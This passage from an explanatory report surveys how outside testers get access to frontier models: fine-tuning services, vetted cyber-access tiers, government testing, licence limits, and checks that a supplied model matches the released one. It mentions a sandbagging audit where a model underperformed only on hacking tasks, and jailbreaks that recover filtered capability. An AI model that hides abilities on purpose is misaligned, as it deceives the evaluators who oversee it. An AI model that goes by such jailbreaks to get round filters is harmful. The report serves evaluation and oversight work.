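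Outsiders could once fine-tune a Claude model too. In November 2024, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* described Bedrock as the only fully managed cloud service that offered this. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Anthropic model, and only in one region. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS had stopped allowing new fine-tuning jobs for the model on 10 March 2026. AWS withdrew it from that region in September.

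None of these services covers Fable, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4. An outsider who suspects that training has hidden a skill in one of them can try only prompts and scaffolds.

### Vetted access for security work

Developers give some outsiders less restricted models, mainly to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026, covering recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models, including Mythos 5.2.

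| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems and developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

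This programme could help outsiders measure what Fable's filters withhold. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so an organisation with Red Team access could give both the same exploit tasks and use Mythos's score as the measure of the model's full capability. An independent researcher could not do this, because individuals can get only Defense access, which doesn't cover exploit development.

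Even an approved organisation might not be allowed to run such a comparison. By default, the programme covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, along with independent bug hunting. It may not cover testing Anthropic's claims about its models.

Anthropic also warns that approved users may still meet some refusals and blocks during permitted work. These would lower the measured full score and make a recovery look more complete than it was. In an invented example, Fable scores 10% with its filter working and 45% after a jailbreak, while Mythos, the unrestricted model, would score 80% without any blocks. The recovered fraction is (45 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 0.5. If leftover blocks reduce Mythos's measured score to 60%, the calculated fraction rises to 0.7.

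Anthropic decides who gets access and, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, considers the legal environment in which an organisation works and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for cyberdefenders, move to the Specialized tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic reviews other applications for that tier with the US government.

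Google runs a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which it announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. It began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the program gives high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies early access to advanced models. Google Cloud has since released "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon to approved customers. It describes them as versions or variants of the public models, which doesn't make clear whether they have the same weights with looser filters, as Mythos does, or different weights.

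OpenAI also appears to give different users access to different cyber models. It will shut down gpt-5.5-cyber-preview in February 2027 and tells that model's users to switch to "the most capable cyber model available to you".

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute has tested both Anthropic's safeguards and the skills they restrict. It attacked Fable's filters around the launch, and Anthropic later gave it early checkpoints of Opus 5 (versions saved during training) to test for cyber skills as it saw fit. The institute allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, far more than most academic researchers could afford. Anthropic published the findings word for word, which made it harder for the company to soften an unwelcome result.

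In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reviewed Fable's safeguards after the Amazon bypass. Anthropic reported that CAISI's verdict was favourable but gave no scores that would let outsiders judge how much the new classifier had improved on the old one.

When the June export controls ended, Anthropic promised US government testers more access and support. It said it would give them early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, a significant amount of computing power, and copies of any new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak.

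Access to both parts lets testers measure what the model can do and how much of that ability an attacker could use. But these are one company's commitments to government, and they don't help a university laboratory that wants to repeat the tests.

### Licences, terms and protection for researchers

Downloadable weights let anyone run the tests in the table's fourth column, but the licence may forbid some of them. Meta's policy for Chameleon prohibits users from removing safety measures or enabling "functionality disabled by Meta", with no exception for research. The Anole team showed that image generation was still in the weights by repairing it, a kind of test the policy appears to forbid. In the same policy, Meta asks people to report problems that could lead to violations, but a researcher may have to break the policy to find one.

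Terms of service can also restrict distillation. Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A researcher who trains a small model on a product's answers to learn which skills transfer uses the same technique as a rival who wants a cheap copy. Even a researcher who doesn't intend to sell the resulting model would have to judge whether it counts as "competing". By contrast, OpenAI explains to customers how to distil a larger OpenAI model into a smaller one, so a researcher could study distillation between OpenAI's models for as long as the fine-tuning service remains available.

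Researchers have some approved routes for reporting jailbreaks. In June, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable. The programme is useful but narrower than a promise not to suspend or sue people for good-faith research the company didn't invite.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one if it exists. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a model or publish their findings. In return, the evaluators must meet conditions such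 as following the developer's disclosure procedure and not deliberately endangering the public.

The code would solve much of the problem of measuring a full score, but developers can withhold this access if a model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. They also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a company could comply while admitting very few.

### Wider access and its risks

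The best argument for wider access is that testers do badly without it. The blue team in the sandbagging audit misjudged most of the models when it could examine their activations but not yet train them. Most outsiders who test a commercial product have even less access, since they can't examine activations.

Developers worry about misuse, theft and copying, and how serious each risk is depends on the kind of access. Mythos's filters are meant to keep attackers from using the unfiltered model, and each additional tester adds an account that someone could steal. Anthropic's security rules for its verification programme reflect these risks. From 15 December, even Defense access will require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer allow long-lived API keys.

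Giving testers the weights creates a more lasting risk, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy. Testers could also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Even a few thousand answers may be enough for this, since Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned a good deal from about that many steps.

Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers would avoid much of this. A tester could send training examples and a scoring program, and the developer could train the model, run the test and return only the scores. The tester could not leak the weights or the model's answers because they would never receive them. Google's reinforcement learning service already does the training step for ordinary customers.

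However, the tester could not read the answers to check for lucky guesses, and would have to trust the developer to report the scores honestly. The developer would also see the test questions and might train its next model on them. The EU code forbids signatories from doing so without the evaluators' permission.

### Checking that the supplied model is the real one

A test of a version supplied by the developer is evidence about the released model only if the two are closely related. They may differ for innocent reasons. For example, the UK institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, and later training could have made the released model better or worse at hacking. A developer could also deliberately supply a weaker model.

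If the supplied version is meant to have the same weights as the product, with only the filters removed, the two should give the same distribution of answers to harmless questions. Suppose a tester asks each of them to name a random colour 1,000 times under identical settings. The product says "blue" 62% of the time and the supplied version 54%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

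√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The gap of 0.08 is about 3.6 times as large, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The versions probably have different weights or hidden instructions. This check doesn't work for a helpful-only version, whose weights should differ from the product's anyway.

Matching answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a developer could supply a model that behaves normally on colours and underperforms only on hacking, much as Oak did in the sandbagging audit. Testers could guard against this by repeating some of the restricted tasks through an approved customer's account, if the programme's rules allow it and the developer doesn't know which account they are using.

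Inspectors could also check the weights without taking a copy. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different code. The developer could give testers the hash of the model they examined, and an inspector could later compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers that handle customers' requests. Some server chips can sign a record of the software they have loaded, which would make it harder to swap the model after the inspector leaves.
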